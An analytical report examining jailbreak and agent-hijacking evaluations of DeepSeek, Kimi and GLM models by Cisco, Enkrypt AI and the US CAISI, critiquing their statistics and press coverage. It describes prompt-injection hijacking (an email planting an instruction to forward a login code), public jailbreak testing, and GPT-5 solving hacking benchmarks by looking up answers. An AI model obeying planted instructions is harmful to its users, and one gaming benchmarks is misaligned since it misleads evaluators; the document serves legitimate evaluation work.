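Even that comparison is weak. Fifty requests spread over six categories leave about eight in each. If all eight attacks in a category succeed, the 95 per cent interval runs from 63 to 100 per cent, so two models could both score 100 per cent and still have quite different true success rates. The category also includes illegal drugs, which are a much smaller danger than a pandemic pathogen.

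### Cisco's theory about cheap training

Cisco suggested that R1 failed because of DeepSeek's cost-saving methods, which it said "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". DeepSeek had reportedly trained the model for about $6 million. Cisco named three methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers; chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model works through a problem and checks itself; and distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one. Later on the same page, Cisco dropped the "may" and wrote that the low budget "comes at a different cost: safety and security".

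Cisco's test couldn't show whether DeepSeek R1's training method weakened its refusals, because the six finished models it compared differed in their developers, data and refusal training as well as in cost. Researchers would need to compare versions of the same model trained with and without the method.

The results don't fit the theory well either. o1-preview is also a reasoning model, and it had the lowest attack success rate of the six. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o came from companies with far larger budgets than DeepSeek's, and the attack nearly always worked on them. Distillation also seems an unlikely cause, because by Cisco's account DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from the large one.

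Later evidence also suggests that reasoning does not necessarily make a model less safe. Conley and Chang tested one of xAI's Grok models with its reasoning mode on and off, and found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded about half as often when reasoning was on.

A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put little effort into teaching R1 to refuse, which a developer could do on any budget. Mazeika and colleagues found that resistance differed widely between model families but was not linked to size within a family, and concluded that training data and methods mattered much more than size.

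Some commentators went well beyond Cisco's claims. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributed DeepSeek's weak protections to the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. A jailbreak test doesn't show a developer's motives, and Meta's Llama also did poorly in Cisco's test, presumably for reasons unrelated to the Party.

### What the headlines left out

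Most of the coverage led with R1's score and gave only some of the others. Cisco's text had encouraged this by stating only R1's rate. Cisco wrote that this contrasted "starkly" with other leading models, such as o1, that had shown "at least partial resistance". Only the chart showed that Llama, another of those models, had stopped two of the 50 attacks.

- Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, a Fortune article, gave o1-preview's 26 per cent as the only comparison.
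- Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, mentioned Llama's 96 per cent near the end but left out GPT-4o.
- Techzine's *DeepSeek is unsafe and its got nothing to do with China* credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with robust guardrails and treated Llama as the only exception.
- TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* did print the 86 per cent, but attributed it to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist.

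In these results, a model's country of origin was a poor guide to its performance. OpenAI's two models were 60 points apart, while R1 and GPT-4o were only 14 points apart. Readers who saw only the attack success rates for R1 (100%) and o1-preview (26%), without GPT-4o's, would likely conclude that the Chinese model was unsafe and American models were fairly safe.

Some journalists were more careful. SecurityWeek named all six models and gave the range for those in the middle. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”* had one of the harshest headlines, but noted that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o. Readers of Cisco's blog also noticed this, and one commented that "the graphic clearly shows that Llama and GPT 4o don't fare much better".

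### Enkrypt AI's ratios

On the same day as Cisco, a Boston company called Enkrypt AI announced its own tests of R1. The headline of its press release, Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek R1 AI model 11x more likely to generate harmful content* (2025), compared R1 with OpenAI's o1. The full results, in Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025), are less uniform:

| Test | R1's failure rate (per cent) | Compared with o1 | Compared with Claude 3 Opus | Compared with GPT-4o |
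|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45 | 11 times | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| Insecure or malicious code | 78 | 4.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| Chemical, biological and cybersecurity content | 13 | 3.5 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| Toxic language | 6.68 | 2.5 times | Claude almost never failed | 4.5 times |
| Bias | 83 | Similar | 3 times | Similar |

A ratio alone doesn't show how often either model fails. If one model failed 11 times in 10,000 tests and another failed once, the first would be 11 times worse, but hardly anyone would care. R1 failed 45 per cent of the harmful-content tests, and the reported ratios imply failure rates of about 4 per cent for o1 and 18 per cent for GPT-4o, which is a serious difference. The same figures mean that o1 passed about 96 per cent of the tests and R1 passed 55 per cent, so o1 was only about 1.7 times as likely to pass, which is as correct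 as "11 times" but less striking.

Ratios also become unstable when the smaller number is close to zero. If o1 had failed 4 tests out of 100, two more failures would have cut the ratio from about 11 to 7.5. Enkrypt AI didn't say in the text of its report how many prompts it used, so readers can't judge how much the ratio of 11 might change.

The ratio also depends on the strength of the attack. In Cisco's test, R1's attack success rate was about 4 times o1-preview's and 1.2 times GPT-4o's. Stronger attacks raise every model's rate, but R1's can't exceed 100 per cent, so the ratio shrinks as the other models' rates get closer to that limit.

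In its press release, Enkrypt AI compared R1 on each of the five tests with whichever American model gave the largest ratio. For instance, it said that R1 was three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus, but not that R1 was about as biased as GPT-4o and o1. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* then turned a comparison with one model, on one kind of test, into a claim about chatbots in general.

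Enkrypt AI's weapons test also calls for caution. The company labelled it CBRN, which normally stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but the questions covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. The press release gave one example, in which R1 explained how mustard gas damages DNA, and called this "a clear biosecurity threat". Mustard gas is a chemical weapon, and knowing how it injures people, which is useful to doctors and toxicologists, is different from knowing how to make it.

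### What the two companies sell

Cisco and Enkrypt AI both sell protection against the weaknesses they reported. Cisco said its test used a method similar to the one in its AI Defense product, and it advised businesses to use third-party guardrails. Enkrypt AI ended its report with a checklist that included guardrails, monitoring and continuous testing, followed by a description of its own platform for detecting, removing and monitoring threats. Its chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, linked the findings to an "AI arms race" between the United States and China.

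As a security company, Cisco profits when customers worry about any model, American or Chinese, whereas Anthropic has an interest in a rival's reputation. This gives Cisco a reason to stress failures but no obvious reason to go easy on OpenAI or Meta, whose models' failures also appeared in its chart. In a later test of eight open-weight models, Cisco had its highest attack success rate against one from the French company Mistral, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Cisco's researchers have since also drawn information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*.

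## The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to Axios's *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously compared DeepSeek's models so broadly with leading American ones. Cisco had measured only whether a model would comply with harmful requests, and Anthropic had added some private biology scores. CAISI tested the models' vulnerability to agent hijacking and jailbreaks, their skill at programming, science and hacking, their political slant, and the cost of using them. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

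It tested seven models:

| Model | Developer | Released in 2025 | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January | Yes |
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | May | Yes |
| V3.1 | DeepSeek | August | Yes |
| Opus 4 | Anthropic | May | No |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August | No |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | August | No |

The original R1 was at a disadvantage because three of the four American models came out more than six months after it. V3.1 came out in the same month as those three, so its results are a fairer comparison.

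### Agent hijacking

NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

CAISI had explained this kind of test in an earlier technical post, which used a public framework called AgentDojo. A test of this type has four steps:

1. The tester gives the agent an ordinary job, called the user task, and simulated tools such as an inbox and a web browser.
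2. The tester hides an instruction to do something harmful in material that the agent will read along the way.
3. The agent works until it finishes or gives up.
4. The tester checks what the agent did. If it carried out the hidden instruction, the attack succeeded.

Suppose a woman asks her AI agent when her dentist's appointment is. The agent searches her inbox, where one email contains an instruction to forward her latest login code to a stranger. A secure agent ignores the instruction and gives her the time, but a hijacked agent forwards the code. It may also give her the time, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

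In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials. R1 tried to pass on one-time two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models, according to Ticong's (2025) press account of the report, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijack attempts and the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. That article is an unsigned trade summary, so its figure is a little less reliable.

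These rates come from different DeepSeek models and different attacks, and neither produces the figure of 12. For two-factor codes, R1's rate was about 9 times the American rate. For phishing emails, no ratio can be calculated because the American rate was zero. NIST's figure of 12 is an average for R1-0528 across attacks whose results evidently varied a lot.

If NIST got its ratio of 12 by dividing one average rate by another, the American models' average was at most 8.3 per cent, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100 per cent. It was probably well below that. If R1-0528's average was around 37 per cent, like R1's rate for two-factor codes, the American average was around 3 per cent.

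A difference of that size matters when choosing a model for an email agent. But the American models are not secure either, because an attacker can send many emails. If each email has an independent 4 per cent chance of hijacking the agent, an attacker who sends 25 has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An agency that replaced DeepSeek with an American model would still need other protections, such as requiring a person to approve outgoing messages.

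Although DeepSeek's models were weaker than the US models at complicated tasks, they followed more of the malicious instructions in CAISI's tests. A weak agent can look secure because it isn't capable enough to do what an attacker asks, so the tests may have understated the gap.

The choice of attacks is a more serious complication. In earlier work, CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version, but new attacks that CAISI wrote specifically for the upgraded model succeeded far more often. CAISI concluded that testers should adapt their attacks to each system, because real attackers will. An attacker who prepares for a particular American model might therefore succeed much more often than 4 per cent of the time. For its later assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) tried 31 hijacking attacks on each model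 and used the most successful.

Even so, hijacking is the finding in the report that bears most directly on ordinary users, and CAISI repeated it in 2026.

### Jailbreaks

CAISI also gave the models overtly malicious requests, reportedly about biology, hacking and cybercrime, using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of these requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

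Cisco had searched for a new wording for each request, but CAISI used a technique that was already in circulation, and Ticong describes the prompts as public. This is closer to what an amateur would do after finding a jailbreak online, and it distinguishes between models better than a persistent search does. However, OpenAI and Anthropic could have trained their models to resist well-known jailbreaks, so the American models' score may not show how well they resist new ones.

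On the same test, Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 per cent for the American models. The American range fits an average of 8 per cent. The DeepSeek range probably describes only R1 and V3.1, since it excludes the 94 per cent reported for R1-0528. That model was the most secure of the three, so it should have had the lowest rate.

DeepSeek's safeguards may not have improved over the summer of 2025. V3.1 was three months newer than R1-0528 and better at most tasks, yet it was easier to jailbreak. V3.1 also came last in SecureBio's biology test.

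#### Whether filters explain the gap

According to Ticong, CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' services. This is very unlikely to be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released those weights. CAISI would have needed access through the companies, whose filters may have blocked some of the requests. DeepSeek's models, which CAISI could run itself, would not have had these filters.

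The result for gpt-oss largely addresses the concern that filters explain the gap. OpenAI publishes the model's weights, so CAISI could run it without filters, just as it ran DeepSeek's models. It reportedly complied with only 6 to 10 per cent of the requests, about the same as the American average. The gap is just as large without filters, so most of it must come from how the developers trained their models. Cisco's test had no comparison as clean as this.

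The result also shows that a developer can train a model to resist a common jailbreak and still publish its weights. This resistance is most useful when a company builds a product on gpt-oss and the product's users can't change the weights.

#### What counted as a response

Ticong describes the successful jailbreaks as "detailed outputs" on subjects such as phishing and malware. This standard seems stricter than HarmBench's rule, but a detailed answer can still be wrong.

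The American reference models still responded to 8 per cent of obviously malicious requests, or about one in 12, and a real attacker could try a second technique if the first failed.

### Capability

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. NIST wrote that the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". The gap was smaller on tests of knowledge and question answering, according to Daily Security Review.

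Ticong gives scores for two of the tests. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges in which the model must find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 (per cent) | American models (per cent) | Gap in percentage points | Extra tasks solved by the American models (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
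| SWE-bench Verified | 55 | 63 to 67 | 8 to 12 | 15 to 22 |
| Cybench | 40 | 74 (GPT-5) | 34 | 85 |

NIST's "20% more" is evidently a relative figure. The two scores on SWE-bench Verified, 67 and 55, are 12 points apart, which makes the higher score about 22 per cent more than the lower.

This score also drew the most specific technical criticism. In *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models, Lambert and Brand (2025) compared CAISI's results for V3.1 with DeepSeek's published results. The two sets of scores agreed within the usual margin of error on three tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE), but CAISI's score on SWE-bench Verified was much lower than DeepSeek's.

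Lambert and Brand concluded that CAISI had understated DeepSeek's performance on one of the field's most important benchmarks. They blamed CAISI's harness, the software that lets a model open files, run code and see the results, and wrote that the harness affects scores on such tests as much as the model does.

They were probably right that the score was too low. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI's researchers noticed the discrepancy themselves. The researchers thought developers' own scores tended to be optimistic, and attributed the differences to agent software, token limits, available tools, randomness and variations in the data. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores were lower than those others reported and gave similar reasons.

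This doesn't show that CAISI exaggerated the American lead, because the American models' scores would also have fallen if CAISI ran them in the same weak harness. But a harness can suit some models better than others, and a better harness might have considerably changed a gap of only 8 to 12 points. The agreement on the other three tests makes it unlikely that CAISI set up DeepSeek's model badly in general.

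The Cybench result is more reliable, though also flawed. CAISI later searched its records for cheating by models and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge by looking up the answer online. It found none for R1 or R1-0528. If GPT-5 had tried each of the 40 challenges once, the three improper solutions would have added 7.5 points to its score. The effect would be smaller if GPT-5 had tried them more than once, as some models did. Either way, most of the 34-point gap would remain.

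DeepSeek's weak hacking skills and weak refusals both count against it for a company choosing an assistant. For someone worried about criminals, the weak refusals raise the risk and the weak skills lower it. V3.1 rarely refused to help with an attack but failed most of the Cybench challenges. GPT-5 refused far more often, but it would have been more useful to an attacker who got past its refusals.

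### Cost and popularity

NIST also reported that GPT-5-mini, an American model, cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks. This surprised people because DeepSeek was famous for being cheap. Its listed prices were low, but CAISI measured the cost of whole tasks, including retries and tool use. Ticong explains that V3.1 needed more attempts, which offset much of the saving.

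The cost result depends on which models CAISI compared. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI chose a smaller American model to match V3.1's performance, explained the choice and acknowledged its limits. The comparison is reasonable, since a customer wants the cheapest model that can do the job, but it does not show that American models in general were cheaper.

MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reversed the comparison incorrectly, writing that DeepSeek's models cost 35 per cent more. If GPT-5-mini costs 35 per cent less than V3.1, then V3.1 costs about 54 per cent more than GPT-5-mini (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

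The finding also went out of date almost immediately. DeepSeek had just released newer models and cut its prices by more than half, according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site. CAISI's evaluation didn't include the newer models. If V3.1 cost $100 for a set of tasks and GPT-5-mini cost $65, a DeepSeek model at half V3.1's price would cost $50 for the same number of attempts, less than GPT-5-mini.

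NIST listed adoption as a fourth area in which DeepSeek lagged, alongside performance, cost and security, though its own figures are mixed. Downloads of DeepSeek's models were about 11 times as high as in January, and V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Ticong reports that this was about 25 per cent more than CAISI's American open-weight comparison model received in its first month.

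Lambert and Brand questioned CAISI's download counts, pointing out that OpenAI ranked first in total Hugging Face downloads because the chart included GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In their own count, they exclude models older than ChatGPT and compressed copies of models. They also remove implausible spikes, such as daily outliers of more than 10 million downloads for one small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such choices can change which country appears to be ahead, so the download data are weak evidence for any claim about who leads.

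### Political narratives

CAISI tested the models for political slant by asking them 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese. It then checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI (2025) later described its measure as the average percentage of the Party's talking points that a model aligns with in its answer to a question.

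NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American ones. Ticong gives the rates for V3.1 as 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. V3.1 therefore repeated few of the narratives in English, though about twice as many as the American models, and the difference was much larger in Chinese.

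The measure may miss some censorship, because a model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre repeats no talking point and would presumably score well. The slant CAISI found would matter to a school or a newsroom, but it has little to do with whether the model is safe for writing code.

### Lutnick's statement and CAISI's disclaimers

In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that the weakness "isn't just technical" and showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

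CAISI was much more careful in the report itself. As quoted by MeriTalk, it wrote that including models did not imply endorsement or "assert their superiority over any other model", even on a specific task. It called the results preliminary and said its measures "are known to have methodological limitations".

It makes more sense to read this disclaimer as limiting the results to these seven models, these tests and CAISI's settings than to take it literally. A literal reading would negate most of the report, since CAISI did find that GPT-5 solved more hacking challenges than V3.1. It would also contradict the first lines of NIST's announcement, which stated that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones. CAISI wrote that the growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security, which fits the narrower reading.

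Lutnick went further than these results support. CAISI tested only one Chinese company's models, which is weak evidence about "foreign AI", a category that also includes French and Canadian models and those of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals. CAISI was also selective about which American models it tested. MeriTalk noted that it left out Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language.

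Lutnick also treated poor performance as a danger. He called relying on foreign AI dangerous because DeepSeek performed poorly, but that is a reason to buy something else. The evidence of danger to users came from the hijacking test, which he didn't mention.

Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington advisory firm, went further, telling Axios that the situation was "like Huawei on steroids". American officials have long suspected Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, of enabling espionage. Kaushik based the comparison on Chinese models' political slant, their rapid spread and how easily people could subvert them. But many readers would have thought first of spying, which none of CAISI's tests had detected. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices.

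### Eric Hartford's objections

The angriest response came from Eric Hartford, a developer who called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford discloses that he makes "uncensored" models such as Dolphin. His work depends on open weights, and he thinks users should decide what a model will do, so he is unlikely to see a low refusal rate as much of a fault. Even so, some of his criticisms are good.

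His main complaint is that NIST implied espionage without evidence. He writes that the report contains no sign of backdoors, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's weights, yet people online took it to mean the weights were compromised. NIST doesn't allege any of this in its announcement. It does describe tests in which agents hijacked by a simulated outside attacker stole login credentials, and a hasty reader could think DeepSeek had designed them to do so. The same page includes a cabinet secretary's remarks about "adversary AI", so the misunderstanding was easy to predict, and NIST could have prevented it with a one-sentence clarification.

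Hartford also accuses NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app and running the weights on one's own computer. He objects that the report counts local downloads while warning about national security. This objection is less convincing, because the weaknesses CAISI tested for are in the downloaded weights.

#### The choice of comparison models

Hartford asks why the evaluation left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama, those of the French company Mistral, and Falcon, from an institute in Abu Dhabi. He argues that including them would have shown that open models in general have weaker safeguards than closed ones. He overlooks gpt-oss, an open-weight model in the test whose low compliance rate shows that publishing weights does not inevitably lead to weak safeguards.

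However, comparing DeepSeek with one open model, gpt-oss, can't show what is typical of open models. CAISI's results could mean that DeepSeek is unusually bad or that gpt-oss is unusually good. Cisco's attack had succeeded against Llama almost as often as against R1, which gives some support to Hartford's suspicion.

Elsewhere in the essay, Hartford calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". He gives no figures, but he and CAISI could both be right. CAISI got its 6 to 10 per cent using a common technique, which OpenAI may well have prepared for. Someone who makes uncensored models for a living would know others. CAISI's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much a new attack can change the result.

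He also wanted a comparison with earlier American models and suggested GPT-3, from 2020, which is too old to be a useful standard for 2025. The American models on sale when R1 came out would have been a better choice, because they would show whether DeepSeek was behind its competitors at the time or only behind models released months later.

#### Private benchmarks and political bias

Hartford calls CAISI's private benchmarks "advocacy research" because nobody else can reproduce them. CAISI had the usual reason for keeping the questions private, which is to prevent models from being trained on them, but it was asking outsiders to trust an evaluator in a department whose secretary was promoting American products.

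The objection affects only part of the report. Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and the three tests that Lambert and Brand checked are all public, and CAISI's numbers held up on those three. Anyone with enough hardware can also test the gap of more than 80 points by downloading DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss and trying public jailbreaks on both.

Hartford correctly points out that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. CAISI asked all the models the same questions about China, so its comparison is fair on that subject, but it can't show which country's models are more politically biased overall. CAISI chose these questions because the administration had asked it to look for foreign influence.

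His complaint about cost is mistaken. He writes that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" and that NIST provided no method, but CAISI's finding was about the cost of completing tasks, and it had explained how it chose the models to compare.

#### What running a model locally protects against

Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American ones with heavy safety training. He says this is because DeepSeek spent less money on safety. He advises developers to test any model they use and to add a second model that screens prompts and answers. CAISI's evaluators would probably agree with that advice.

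But his list of what NIST "actually found" includes only jailbreaks, political slant, performance and cost, followed by "That's it." He leaves out hijacking, which matters because his central argument is that a model running on one's own computer sends no data anywhere. He invites readers to check this by downloading DeepSeek's weights and watching their network traffic while the model runs.

He is right about a chatbot with no tools, and the test would show no traffic. That wouldn't rule out a backdoor, which might stay inactive until triggered, but it would show that the model was not sending data to Beijing. An agent is different because its owner has deliberately connected it to email or the web. If someone runs R1 as an agent and it reads a message containing a planted instruction to forward a login code, it can send out the code even though its weights stay on the owner's machine.

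## US and UK government evaluations of later Chinese models

CAISI kept testing Chinese models after its DeepSeek evaluation, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results of its own. Most of this later work measured the models' capabilities. Of the four models CAISI assessed between December 2025 and July 2026, only GLM-5.2 went through a full set of tests for refusals, jailbreaks and hijacking.

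| Model | Developer | Assessment published | Capability | Refusals and jailbreaks | Agent hijacking | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (Zhipu) | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Hacking only | One remark | No | No |

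People who cite these assessments in arguments about safety can easily miss what they left out. CAISI, for example, found V4 Pro well behind the best American models but didn't measure how often it refuses harmful requests. The research group FAR.AI tested that separately.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its assessment five weeks later. CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models solved 40 per cent of the Cybench hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. The improvement over V3.1 was larger on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, where K2 Thinking scored 50.5 per cent and V3.1 scored 36.7. On one set of competition mathematics problems, K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5.

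CAISI also repeated its test for Chinese Communist Party talking points, with more questions and in four languages. K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These rates aren't comparable with those CAISI published for V3.1 in September because it had since added questions.

Few people were using K2 Thinking at that point. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age. Chinese models became much more popular over the following year. Hall cites a Mozilla report showing that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models.

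### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which would imply a gap of only two months. CAISI found that the model performed more like GPT-5, released in August 2025.

CAISI gets its estimate by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

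p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores and converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. The lag in months comes from comparing V4 Pro's rating with those of earlier American models.

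The scores behind these ratings vary a lot by subject:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro (per cent) | Opus 4.6 (per cent) | GPT-5.5 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74 | 79 | 81 |
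| FrontierScience | Scientific reasoning | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter Interconnects, Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out that the first three benchmarks account for the large difference in ratings. They objected that CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

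CAISI's weighting made these three benchmarks count for more. It weighted five subjects equally, then divided each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. In V4 Pro's evaluation, hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, while mathematics had three. If the weights applied to these nine benchmarks alone, the first three would make up half of the total (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/10).

Those three tests still deserve attention, because a mathematics test on which every model scores above 90 per cent can't show much of a gap. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified but 34 points behind on the private PortBench. Training on leaked public questions could explain the wider gap on PortBench, but so could PortBench's greater difficulty. Leaks can't be the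 whole explanation, since V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

Brand and Lambert also repeated their 2025 objection to CAISI's harness. CAISI gave every model the same simple setup and a fixed budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Developers train their models to work in more elaborate coding tools, so Brand and Lambert thought a fair comparison would let each model use the one it was trained for. That would be closer to how people use the models, but it would make it harder to tell whether a result came from the model or the tool. CAISI checked its setup for serious errors by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

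Another index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a similar statistical method with different benchmarks. Brand and Lambert report that it has shown a gap of three to seven months since R1. Brand thinks the gap between open and closed models is smaller in practice than Lambert does. V4 Pro was clearly behind, but the eight-month figure depends heavily on the mix of tests. It averages results from subjects as different as mathematics, where V4 Pro slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on all three tests, and hacking, where it was far behind.

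CAISI's finding on price was more favourable to DeepSeek than in 2025. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

### Safeguard tests of GLM-5.2

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

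Like DeepSeek, Z.ai claimed more for its model than the evaluation found. It put GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 41.7 per cent on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6. Z.ai published no results for hacking, safeguards or hijacking.

#### Malicious hacking requests

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, such as developing malicious code, sabotaging a system or evading common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks have legitimate uses. CAISI gave each model the requests first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model.

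In 2025, CAISI measured 94 per cent compliance for DeepSeek's R1-0528. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both conditions, even though CAISI now had 30 jailbreaks to choose from. With only 30 requests, each answer changes GLM-5.2's rate by more than three percentage points, but that is far too little to explain the difference.

CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. For each request, it listed the keywords a useful answer would include and counted how many appeared. The most effective jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, which a simple attack success rate would not have shown.

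#### Building exploits

GLM-5.2 behaved differently on practical work, and never refused in CAISI's test of 10 tasks from ExploitBench. CAISI gave it a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and had it work as an agent to build the most powerful exploit it could. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, for instance to run an attacker's commands on someone else's computer. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, up to a limit of 300.

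Ten tasks are a small sample. Even if GLM-5.2 would refuse 30 per cent of such tasks, there would be nearly a 3 per cent chance of seeing no refusals in ten (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). Still, the contrast with the malicious requests is clear, and CAISI attributes this to the exploit tasks having no openly malicious framing. If so, someone who wants GLM-5.2 to build an exploit may only need to avoid saying why they want it.

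Refusing all requests to build exploits would hinder security teams, who build them to find out how serious a flaw is. A model can't easily tell a defender from an attacker by the task alone. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its own systems, refusals by American models hampered the work.

#### Biology questions

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, with and without jailbreaks, and its answers contained more relevant detail. It answered fewer of these questions than the other Chinese models did. As in the hacking test, jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

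CAISI scored compliance and detail in this test but not accuracy. An answer with the right keywords, such as the names of materials and techniques, could score well even if the procedure would fail. The result therefore shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing to discuss dangerous biology, but not that it would help someone make a pathogen.

#### Hijacking

For the hijacking tests, CAISI hid instructions for each of four harmful tasks in three places: an email, a calendar event and a document. For each combination of task and place, it picked the most successful of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate on another set so that lucky results on the first would not inflate the rate.

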